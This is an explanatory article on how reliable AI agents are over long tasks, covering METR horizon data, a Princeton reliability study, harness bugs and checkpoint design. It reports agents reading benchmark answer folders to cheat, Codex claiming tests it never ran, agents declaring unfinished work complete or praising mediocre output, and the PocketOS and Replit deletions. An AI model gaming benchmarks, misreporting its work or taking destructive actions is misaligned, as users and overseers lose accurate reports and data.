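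Agents can repair their mistakes, so how often they do so can matter as much as how often they make them. The step-by-step arithmetic leaves this out because it treats every error as final. A coding agent that runs its program and gets an error message, for example, can fix the fault and carry on. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps contain an unrepaired error. Its chance of completing 100 steps is then 90%, compared with 37% if it repaired none.

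Ord thought the half-life pattern suggested that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from mistakes. The people in METR's study succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may have been better at correcting their mistakes, but Ord points out that the human curve mixes people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody corrected anything.

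Telling a language model to check its work has had mixed results. Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck a running total before each new addition. Google's Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checking used up their context windows and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, set to write out their reasoning before answering, hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

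Correct information from outside works better. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small model, process a long series of records and number each one. Partway through, Serval replaced the number in the model's latest answer with one that was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When each later message began with a reminder of the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. The reminder came from a program that already had the right answer. Software tests can sometimes provide similar corrections for a coding agent, but there is no equivalent test for whether an old email still matters to its owner.

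An agent can also repair only damage that is reversible. It can rewrite a faulty function repeatedly, but noticing a wrong deletion doesn't restore the files. The PocketOS agent could describe its mistake in detail after the database was gone. For destructive actions, the chance of making an error matters far more than the chance of noticing it later.

### Errors that lead to more errors

An uncorrected mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a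 mistake. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect, so length alone wasn't the problem for them. But their accuracy still dropped as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far.

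In the same experiment, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning models could also do far more additions in one go. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 additions.

The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed agent runs from three benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures resembled it in GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% in the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% in the simulated household ALFWorld. These figures are rough because an agent can repeat a failed search for other reasons and the researchers had to rely on short descriptions of what went wrong.

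In later experiments, reasoning reduced the problem but did not always remove it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems together with a failed attempt at each, and told them to check the attempt before solving the problem afresh. On a set of difficult competition problems, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% accuracy. On another set, which had only 13 problems, GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%. Both models lost almost nothing on some other sets. In a follow-up, models still did worse on most tasks when told outright that the attempt was wrong.

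*Pigeonholing* (2026) includes the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. On spatial reasoning problems, its accuracy without earlier mistakes in the conversation correlated only moderately with its accuracy with them (0.52, against 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro). The correlation doesn't show how much accuracy fell. None of these experiments covers GPT-6 Astra, and a failed attempt at a maths problem is rather different from a long history of tool calls. Self-conditioning was severe in 2025 models that answered directly and much weaker in the best reasoning models of early 2026, but its effect on agents at the end of 2026 is unknown.

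Different kinds of error can also change at different rates, which a single per-step error rate would hide. In a 400-record version of Serval's task, Qwen3-8B also had to spot repeated records. Its rate of first errors in spotting them rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because some of the later repeats matched records much further back. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, but when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the counting failed in all 20 runs.

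### Tasks an agent cannot do

METR's data show that agents often fail the same task repeatedly, whereas the half-life model treats failure as chance, so that a second attempt might succeed. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had had an even chance of success, all six attempts at a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

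Averaging over such a mixture can make the agent's behaviour appear to change during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks and 56% on two-hour tasks, so the risk of failure appears to be 28% in the first hour and 22% in the second. By the eleventh hour, the apparent risk is down to 7%. It falls because the hard tasks contribute almost no successes at the longer lengths, even though the hourly risk within each task stays constant.

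### Whether the failure rate really changes

In February 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate, concluding that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, *k*, for how the failure rate changes over time. The rate is constant if *k* = 1 and falls if *k* is lower. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that *k* was below 1 for every model. It was typically about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

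That conclusion doesn't follow from the curve alone, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would give the same result. Ord noted this possibility himself in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any METR-style curve with β no higher than 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, or from tasks whose failure rate rises as the agent works. A better fit to the same curve therefore can't show how the failure rate changes within a task.

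If each task's failure rate stays constant from start to finish, the chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding once at a similar two-hour task. Zhao found that, for several leading models in METR's data, two successes at the shorter task were more common than one success at the longer task, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. This inference assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task.

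Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic and found that it did not hold. Qwen3-8B worked through chains of 24 and 48 steps that began with the same 24 steps. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a larger gap with chains of 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to have caused much of the difference. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and presented the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

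Both models are small and neither was working as an agent, so the size of the effect may not be the same for larger models or agents. Still, the experiment gives a reason to split a long job into parts and check the result of each before starting the next. It also shows why a 16-hour task may be harder than two consecutive 8-hour tasks, even if the work is the same.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

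These disagreements matter little near the 50% horizon, where data are plentiful, but they matter a great deal at the higher reliability that many users need. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and *k* = 0.6, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon of about 50 seconds, compared with 14 minutes under the half-life model. Ord notes that Weibull and logistic curves fitted to the same data can differ by a factor of 20 at 99% reliability, and that the data don't clearly favour either.

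Even the 80% horizon depends on the choice of curve. METR's March note found that reasonable alternatives could double it for recent models, or cut the 50% horizon by up to 35%. Failures on easy tasks can also raise the 50% horizon, because they make the logistic curve flatter. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, the curve became steeper and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, which changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

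METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A figure for software also wouldn't apply to other work. A January note by METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. At that ratio, 16 hours of programming would correspond to about 10 to 24 minutes of clicking through websites.

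The same uncertainty affects forecasts. Ord calculated in 2025 that if horizons kept doubling every seven months, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%. With the Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 instead, the gap is about six years. These calculations give good reason to expect dependable performance well after the first success, but not a date. They also treat stopping halfway through an inbox and deleting the whole inbox as the same failure.

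## Benchmarks that repeat the same task

Most benchmarks report an agent's average success rate, which doesn't show whether the agent would succeed at the same task twice. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs. Agent A always solves the same half of the tasks and fails the rest, while Agent B has a 50% chance of solving each task. Agent A's owner can learn which tasks to give it, but Agent B may fail at a task it has already completed.

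Running each task several times shows whether an agent succeeds reliably or only occasionally. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* and its runs are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. A benchmark averages these figures over its tasks.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
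|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@5 | 50% | 97% |
| Pass^5 | 50% | 3% |

Pass@k is more useful when someone can tell a good run from a bad one. A programmer with thorough tests could run Agent B five times, keep a version that passes, and do almost twice as well as with Agent A. Agents may not be able to make that choice themselves, since a 2026 study in the review by Albayaydh and colleagues found that ten leading agents could not reliably identify which of several attempts had solved a task. Pass^k matters more when each run takes effect immediately, as when an agent pays refunds to customers.

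Real agents fall somewhere between A and B, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks of about two hours.

### The Princeton study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

The benchmark τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024. The agent works in customer service for an airline or an online shop. It has company rules to follow and tools for reading and changing a database, and another language model plays the customer. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state, so an agent that promises a refund but never issues it fails.

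Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 52.8% on the original tasks and 71.8% on the checked ones, according to Princeton's *Provider*, a listing of results for Google's models. A wrong answer key also makes a sound agent look overconfident, because the benchmark marks its confident, correct answers as failures.

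The other benchmark was GAIA, a set of factual questions that people usually answer correctly but that require an agent to search the web, open files or run code. Rabanser and colleagues used 165 of them. According to the project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents could cheat by reading the correct answers in a folder they had access to, and some went directly to online copies of the benchmark. The team removed the answers and blocked the copies before producing the final results.

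### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took their definition of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. The definition has four dimensions, which they measure with twelve scores from 0 to 1.

**Consistency** covers whether repeated runs end the same way, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts. To measure outcome consistency, the researchers take the share of a task's runs that succeeded, double it, subtract 1 and square the result. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an even split scores 0. Agent A would score 1. Agent B's score would approach 0 over many runs but average 0.2 over five, because four or five results would often match by chance.

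An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, so four successes out of five scored the same as an even split. The corrected formula gives four successes out of five a score of 0.36. Consistency scores from the preprint are therefore not comparable with the final ones.

**Robustness** is accuracy under altered conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. To alter the conditions, the researchers made tools fail, changed the format of data and tool interfaces, and reworded the instructions.

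**Predictability** is how well an agent's confidence predicts whether it succeeded. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration compares these ratings with actual success rates, so an agent should succeed on 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The main predictability score combines the two. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the rating, as a fraction, and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

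**Safety** combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how severe the violations are. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read the record of each run and judged both. Low-severity violations have a weight of 0.25, medium ones 0.5 and high ones 1.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

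### Consistency

The paper describes five runs of each task, but the published τ-bench scores fit three runs. Every accuracy figure for the 26 checked tasks is a multiple of 1/78, and 78 is three times 26. With three runs, the accuracy and consistency scores are enough to work out how many tasks had mixed results, and almost enough to tell how many the agent solved every time. The table shows what can be calculated for an early model and two recent ones from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

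| Result on τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 7 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 5 of 26 |
| Tasks solved in all three runs | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |

Over two years, the number of tasks that the agent solved every time rose from at most three to at least 18. Outcome consistency barely rose, which Rabanser and colleagues treat as a sign that reliability lags behind capability. The score hardly changed because an agent also gets full marks for failing a task every time, which is how Claude 3 Haiku got most of its 0.761. Someone choosing an agent for customer service would care far more about the last row of the table than about the consistency score.

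GPT-5.5 also resembled Agent A more than Agent B. If its successes had been spread evenly over the tasks, it would have solved only about 13 in all three runs.

GPT-5.5 was much less consistent on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* puts its accuracy at 62.8%, and the full GAIA results in Princeton's *Benchmark* put its outcome consistency at 0.60. It must therefore have answered at least four in ten questions correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. GPT-5.2 had a similar consistency of 0.58 but an accuracy of 33.2%. Compared with GPT-5.5, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had lower accuracy (52.5%) but higher consistency (0.73).

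Agents that reached the same outcome tended to choose a similar mix of actions each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Costs also varied, especially on GAIA, where GPT-5.5's resource score of 0.61 corresponds to a typical variation of about half the average cost, compared with about a sixth on τ-bench.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. Runs varied even though the researchers set temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero wherever the model allowed it. Rounding differences and the load on a company's servers can still change a model's output at that setting.

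### Rewordings and broken tools

To test sensitivity to wording, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that people use when they type quickly. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its accuracy, falling from about 47% to 32%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, released about a year later, kept 88%. GPT-5.2 kept 73% and GPT-5.5 kept 91%. The newer models lost less accuracy, but rewording could still lower the score of one of the best by about nine percentage points.

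Some of that loss may come from the rewriting. GPT-4o was instructed to preserve all the information, but the only automatic checks that the paper describes removed stray formatting and texts shorter than ten characters. In one published example, the original question asks about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the rewrite asks for the population of Paris, which gives away part of the answer. Other rewrites could have lost a detail that the agent needed.

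Most models appeared to handle broken tools well. Rabanser and colleagues set faults such as timeouts and server errors to occur in 20% of calls, and most models kept nearly all their accuracy. The researchers find it odd that agents cope with real technical failures but have trouble with casual phrasing.

However, the fault test was much gentler than the 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The three retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of working, respectively, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time and the agent receives an error in about 2% of calls. Even so, GPT-5.2 lost 38% of its accuracy on GAIA, while GPT-5.5 lost none. The near-perfect scores are good evidence that most agents can handle an occasional error, but weak evidence of how they would handle a service that stays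 down for an hour.

### Confidence and rule violations

Calibration improved more clearly, rising on τ-bench from 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.73 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for GPT-5.5. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 was especially well calibrated, and Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident.

An agent can be well calibrated and still be unable to identify its own failures. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its ratings don't help users decide which results to check. Its main predictability score would be 0.84, the same as GPT-5.5's on τ-bench.

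GPT-5.5 had some ability to tell its successes from its failures, with a discrimination score of 0.72 on τ-bench against 0.57 for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 0.52, close to guessing, even though it succeeded in 80.8% of runs. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found no general improvement in discrimination, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Discrimination matters more than calibration for a company that wants its agent to pass doubtful cases to a person.

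Agents improved most at following rules. The next table shows the share of τ-bench runs in which GPT-4o judged that the agent broke at least one rule.

| Model | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3% |

The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Others included changing a booking without permission and failing to verify a customer's identity. The gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is one run out of 78, so it doesn't suggest that the newer model was worse. The fall from 64% to single figures is far too large to be due to chance.

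Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low or moderate in severity. Recent models commit few violations, but not all of them are minor. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both have an average severity weight of about 0.6, and an average above 0.5 requires at least one violation in the highest category. Agents committed almost no violations on GAIA, probably because answering factual questions gives them little opportunity to cause damage.

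### Whether capability brings reliability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measurement, despite the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. They accept that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can correctly report full confidence every time. But they reply that today's agents are far from perfect, and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as the old ones become easy. They add that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. If one always fails at the same tasks, its owner can find the cause or avoid giving it those tasks.

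Pass^k can be used to calculate how good an agent has to be before the objection holds. For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when the agent is equally likely to fail every task, as with Agent B, and highest when all its failures are on the same tasks, as with Agent A.

| Average success rate | Lowest pass^5 | Highest pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 80% | 33% | 80% |
| 95% | 77% | 95% |
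| 99% | 95% | 99% |

An average success rate of 99% is almost enough to describe an agent. At 80%, roughly the average for the best models in the study, an agent might succeed in all five attempts on a third of its tasks or on four-fifths of them.

The Princeton results support both sides to some extent. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but less consistent, so a more accurate model isn't always more consistent. On τ-bench, however, more capable models succeeded every time on many more tasks and committed far fewer violations than models did in 2024.

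The claim that two years of progress brought only small gains in reliability also depends on how the researchers calculated their overall score. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.70 on τ-bench, although it failed in four runs out of five and broke a rule in nearly two out of three. It scored well on consistency because it failed consistently, and its robustness was 0.98 because altered conditions hardly reduced its already low accuracy. The overall score excluded safety, so breaking rules didn't lower it. GPT-5.5's score of 0.89 looks like a modest improvement because such a poor agent had already scored 0.70.

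The overall score also depends on accuracy more than Rabanser and colleagues intend. An agent that always reports its true average success rate gets a predictability score of 0.75 if that rate is 50% and 0.91 if it is 90%, even though it is no better at recognising its failures in the second case. The separate scores are therefore more informative than the overall one, and pass^k is the simplest answer to the question most users have.

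### When variation is useful

Another objection is that consistent behaviour isn't always desirable. A brainstorming agent would be little use if it produced the same ideas every time, and an agent that always follows the same steps may get stuck when a website changes. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out or reweight any score that doesn't suit their purpose. They also note that training an agent to be more consistent could discourage the exploration it needs to find better methods.

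This reply works well for the steps an agent takes, but less well for outcomes when a task has only one correct result. A customer who is entitled to a refund does not benefit from an agent that tries refusing it. Varied outcomes are useful in such cases only if a person or program checks several attempts before any takes effect.

### A narrow base

The study used only two benchmarks, which cover little of what agents do, and only one harness for each. A different harness might have produced different results. Tests of full coding products such as Claude Code and Codex are planned. The study also used an older programming interface for OpenAI's models, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

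Using a language model as judge adds another source of error, as the paper acknowledges. The judge, GPT-4o, is older and less capable than many of the agents it assessed, and could miss a subtle violation or report one that didn't happen. The paper proposes comparing its judgements with those of people in later work.

The runs were also short, with a limit of ten minutes for each GAIA task and five minutes for each τ-bench task. Neither benchmark tests what happens after hours of work, when small errors may have accumulated and compaction may have removed an instruction.

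Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given early warning of the Replit deletion, for instance by testing whether the agent still obeyed the ban on deleting the database when someone reworded it. That is a sensible test, but they didn't run it on Replit's agent. A high score on rebooking flights would not have shown that the agent would respect a code freeze.

### Newer models

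The newest model in the study is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. The Princeton team says it had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and the study also predates Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The finding that consistency improved slowly therefore applies to models released up to the spring of 2026, and newer models may be considerably more consistent.

Companies and benchmark organisers do repeat tasks with newer models, but often only to make the average more precise. Anthropic reports Claude Opus 5.5's result on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The standard error measures uncertainty in the average, so it doesn't show whether the agent solved the same tasks each time. The benchmark's public leaderboard runs each task five times, which would be enough to calculate pass^5.

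OpenAI's LifeVal average of 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how reliably the model can repeat a chore. It would complete about 34% of the chores five times in a row if every chore carried the same risk of failure on each run, but almost 81% if the same chores always failed and the rest always succeeded.

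## Why long runs stop, stall or end too early

The Princeton tests cut agents off after five or ten minutes, but many failures only appear in runs that last hours. Suppose a service that an agent depends on breaks down once every 100 hours on average. The chance of a breakdown is 0.2% during a ten-minute run and 11% during a 12-hour run. A long run may also fill the context window, continue after a login expires or need an answer from the user while they are asleep.

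### Model faults and harness faults

Bug reports give a broad view of how runs break. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-source projects: the coding agents Codex and Gemini-CLI, and the agent-building toolkits LangChain and CrewAI. From 32,373 issues filed up to April 2026, the study kept 3,037 bug reports that involved a model call and had enough discussion to analyse.

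In 255 of these reports, the failure depended on a particular response from the model and on how the harness handled it. The other 2,782, about eleven times as many, described ordinary software faults that did not depend on what the model wrote, some of them caused by network problems. The table shows what users saw in the 255 cases.

| What the user saw | Reports |
|---|---|
| A wrong result with no warning | 108 |
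| A crash, or a session that could not continue | 71 |
| An error message in place of a reply | 34 |
| The same action over and over | 33 |
| No visible progress at all | 9 |

The same model mistake had different consequences in different harnesses. When a model gave a tool an unsuitable value, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 reports. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model so it could try again, and 13 of its 29 reports described a loop. CrewAI showed the user the raw error in 5 of 7 reports.

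Crashes made up 79% of the LangChain reports but 2% of the Codex reports. Of the 82 Codex reports, 56 described a wrong result with no warning. A finished product probably catches more errors than a toolkit, which leaves the failures hardest to notice. These figures are shares of reports rather than runs, and they leave out any failures that users missed.

*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) covers only defects in the harness, using 409 fixed bugs from five toolkits, reported up to August 2025. Crashes and error messages accounted for 54%, steps in the wrong order (including early exits) for 5%, and slow or frozen runs for 2%. About half of the bugs came from general programming mistakes, such as unhandled cases. Only 17 were in LangGraph, a popular toolkit for long-running agents, so the study is weak evidence about that toolkit.

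Users and developers often disagree about where to fix a fault. In 168 of the 255 cases that Chen and colleagues analysed, users blamed the harness or submitted a change to it. Developers adopted a harness fix in 62 cases and explicitly attributed 39 to the model, but in most of the rest they took no clear position. One way to settle such a dispute is to change only the model or only the harness and see whether the failure disappears.

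### Outside faults and lost state

The right response to a fault outside the agent depends on the fault. If a service limits how many requests it accepts per minute, the harness can retry, waiting longer each time. If a login has expired, waiting doesn't help, because someone has to log in again. An agent that tries to work around the problem can do serious damage, as the PocketOS agent did.

Timeouts can also go wrong inside the harness. In one Codex report, a command timed out and the harness ended its main process, but a second process that the command had started kept running and held the output channel open. The harness waited for the output to finish, so Codex displayed "working" indefinitely, although the model had done nothing unusual.

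A crash of the harness itself can be worse. If the harness kept the run's history only in working memory, the agent loses its record of which steps it has finished and which actions the user has approved. Files in a temporary workspace may disappear too. But the crash doesn't undo any emails or payments the agent has already sent, and a new run that starts from the original request may send them again.

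Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar problem in the company's hosting service. Engineers had put the harness, the workspace and the history into a single container, a closed-off environment on a server. When the container failed, the whole session was lost. The engineers had trouble finding the cause because a harness bug, a network fault and a dead container all looked the same from outside.

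The history is now in a log outside the container, and the harness adds each event to it as the run proceeds. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event, so the log acts as a checkpoint.

A checkpoint is useful only if the saved history is sound. In a Gemini-CLI report, the history had unequal numbers of tool calls and tool results, and Google's server rejected it. Every later message resent the same history, so the user could not continue the conversation. Restoring an exact copy of that history would have reproduced the error.

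### How an agent can pay twice

A checkpoint also cannot show what happened after its last entry. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for $480. The model returns a tool call, and the harness logs it and sends the request to the bank. The bank transfers the money, but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives, and the harness reports a timeout.

The harness can't distinguish this from a request that never reached the bank. If it retries automatically, or the model treats the timeout as a failure and calls the tool again, the supplier receives $960. A crash at the same moment has the same effect. The log ends with a payment request and no result, so the invoice appears unpaid when the agent resumes.

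Changing when the harness marks the invoice as paid only replaces one error with another. If it marks the invoice before sending the payment request, a crash between the two steps leaves the supplier unpaid. If it waits for confirmation, a crash can lead to a second payment.

The standard fix is an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended payment. The harness creates and saves the key before the first request, then sends the same key with every retry. If the bank has already processed that key, it returns the original confirmation without paying again.

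This works only if the bank supports such keys and the retry reuses the original key. If the model makes a fresh tool call and the harness gives it a new key, the bank treats it as a new payment. Basing the key on the supplier and invoice number avoids that. If a service doesn't support keys, the agent can check the account's recent transactions before paying again, though a recent payment may not have appeared yet.

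| What the log contains after a restart | What may have happened | Safe next step |
|---|---|---|
| No payment request | The harness sent nothing | Pay |
| A request but no result | The bank may or may not have paid | Retry with the same key, or check the account |
| A request and a confirmation | The bank paid | Go on to the next job |

Automatic retries like those in the Princeton tests are harmless when an agent looks up a flight, but they can charge a card twice. Neither bug study has a separate category for completed actions that an agent repeated after a restart, so they don't show how often this happens. If a company made 1,000 payments a day and lost one confirmation in 10,000, unsafe retries would cause about one double payment every ten days.

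### A full context window

A single tool result can exceed the context window. A CrewAI user asked for one database record, but the agent retrieved ten thousand. The harness added them all to the prompt, and the next request to the model failed. A harness can prevent this by limiting how much of each result it adds.

When the history grows more gradually, compaction keeps the run going, but the agent may lose track of its progress. In another Codex report, the agent had edited several files when the harness compacted the history into a note that did not mention those files. The agent then made a new plan as if it had just started, and waited for the user. No warning appeared, so the user had to compare the chat with the files to find out what had happened.

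Compaction also takes time, because the agent normally pauses while a model writes the summary. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that these pauses took up 26% to 44% of running time in tests of coding and web research. In the paper's alternative, the agent continues with the full history while another process prepares the summary. A model then compares the summary with the agent's latest steps and corrects it if it omits something the agent used.

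This raised success rates by up to 8.8 percentage points and cut running time by up to 40%. About 90% of the compaction failures in the tests were omissions, which a check against the agent's next steps is well suited to catching. The tests used two fairly small open models, so larger models may benefit less.

Some models stop early as the context window fills. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work as it approached its apparent limit, a behavior the company's engineers call "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix it, so they cleared the window completely and started a fresh agent with notes on the work so far. When they ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness, the behavior disappeared and the resets became unnecessary. Since only the model had changed, this is good evidence that the problem came from Sonnet 4.5.

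### Repeated loops

An agent can keep working without making progress. In one Gemini-CLI report, the model tried to replace a passage in a file, but the text it gave did not exactly match the original, so the editing tool returned an error. The agent read the file again, made the same mistake and repeated this cycle until it reached a limit or the user closed the session. Each attempt cost money and added another failure to the history.

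Software can easily detect identical tool calls and end the run after, say, five of them. Slightly different calls that achieve nothing are harder to catch. A limit on steps or spending stops both kinds, but it may also interrupt a slow run that would have succeeded.

Long histories seem to make loops more likely. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which web agents succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on less than 10% when the same tasks came after a long history. The information the agents needed was still in the context window, but in most failures they had lost track of the goal or become stuck in loops.

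### Declaring success too soon

In *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, the GitHub user ericfode summarises how agents stopped too early in Anthropic's first long projects. Agents attempted too much in one session and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In later sessions, agents found a partly built program and declared the project finished. They also marked features as complete without testing them from start to finish.

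Other agents have reported work that never took place. Codex told one user that it had run tests in a web browser, but it had no access to the tools it needed and the log showed no calls to them. In another case, Codex wrote that it was "continuing now" when its turn had ended. A user proposed that Codex alert people whenever a run stops unexpectedly, but a developer replied that little would help except better training of the model. An alert would still keep users from waiting for an agent that had stopped, though it would not make the agent finish the job.

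An agent may also appear to give up because the model returns nothing. This happened in Gemini-CLI, often after the agent had loaded many files at once. At first, the harness dropped the user's latest request and continued without a warning. Developers then changed it to retry automatically and display an error if every retry failed.

Teams of agents can finish early when one agent doesn't wait for the others. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures in such teams, sorts 14 types into three groups. Albayaydh and colleagues list these groups as specification issues, misalignment between agents and verification failures. Premature completion often involves verification failures, because nobody has checked the work before the team reports success.

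The harness can also end a run too early. In one bug that Zhang and colleagues describe, a manager agent in the toolkit SmolAgents returned an incomplete answer before it had collected the results of all the subtasks. In another, the toolkit AutoGen mishandled a loop in the workflow, so no agent started and the run ended. Developers fixed both bugs in the toolkits, although the first looks like a poor decision by the model.

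### Progress files and separate checks

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* (November 2025) describes a harness for projects too long for one context window. An initialiser agent sets up the project in the first session. In each later session, a coding agent makes some progress and records it in a file. The agent in the next session starts by reading that file and the project's Git history.

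According to a 2026 talk page from the conference organiser AI Engineer, the initialiser also turns the user's request into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests. A new agent can therefore see that a half-built program is unfinished.

*Long-Running Harness*, a summary of the design by the software vendor Zapvol, calls the saved information "lossless and always available". That is fair for the Git history, but the model writes the progress file, so the file can falsely report success, just as a final message can.

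Anthropic's next harness, which InfoQ (2026) reported on in April, added an independent check. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator tests the running program in a browser by clicking through it as a user would. Anthropic separated the last two roles because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre.

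Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent, both using Opus 4.5, by asking each to build a program for making video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The three-agent harness produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. Anthropic describes only one run of each for this task, so the comparison doesn't show how often the extra agents help or how much of the benefit came from the evaluator.

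At first, the evaluator would identify a real fault, decide that it wasn't serious and approve the work. Anthropic's engineer read its logs and rewrote its instructions several times before its judgements were acceptable, and even then it missed some bugs.

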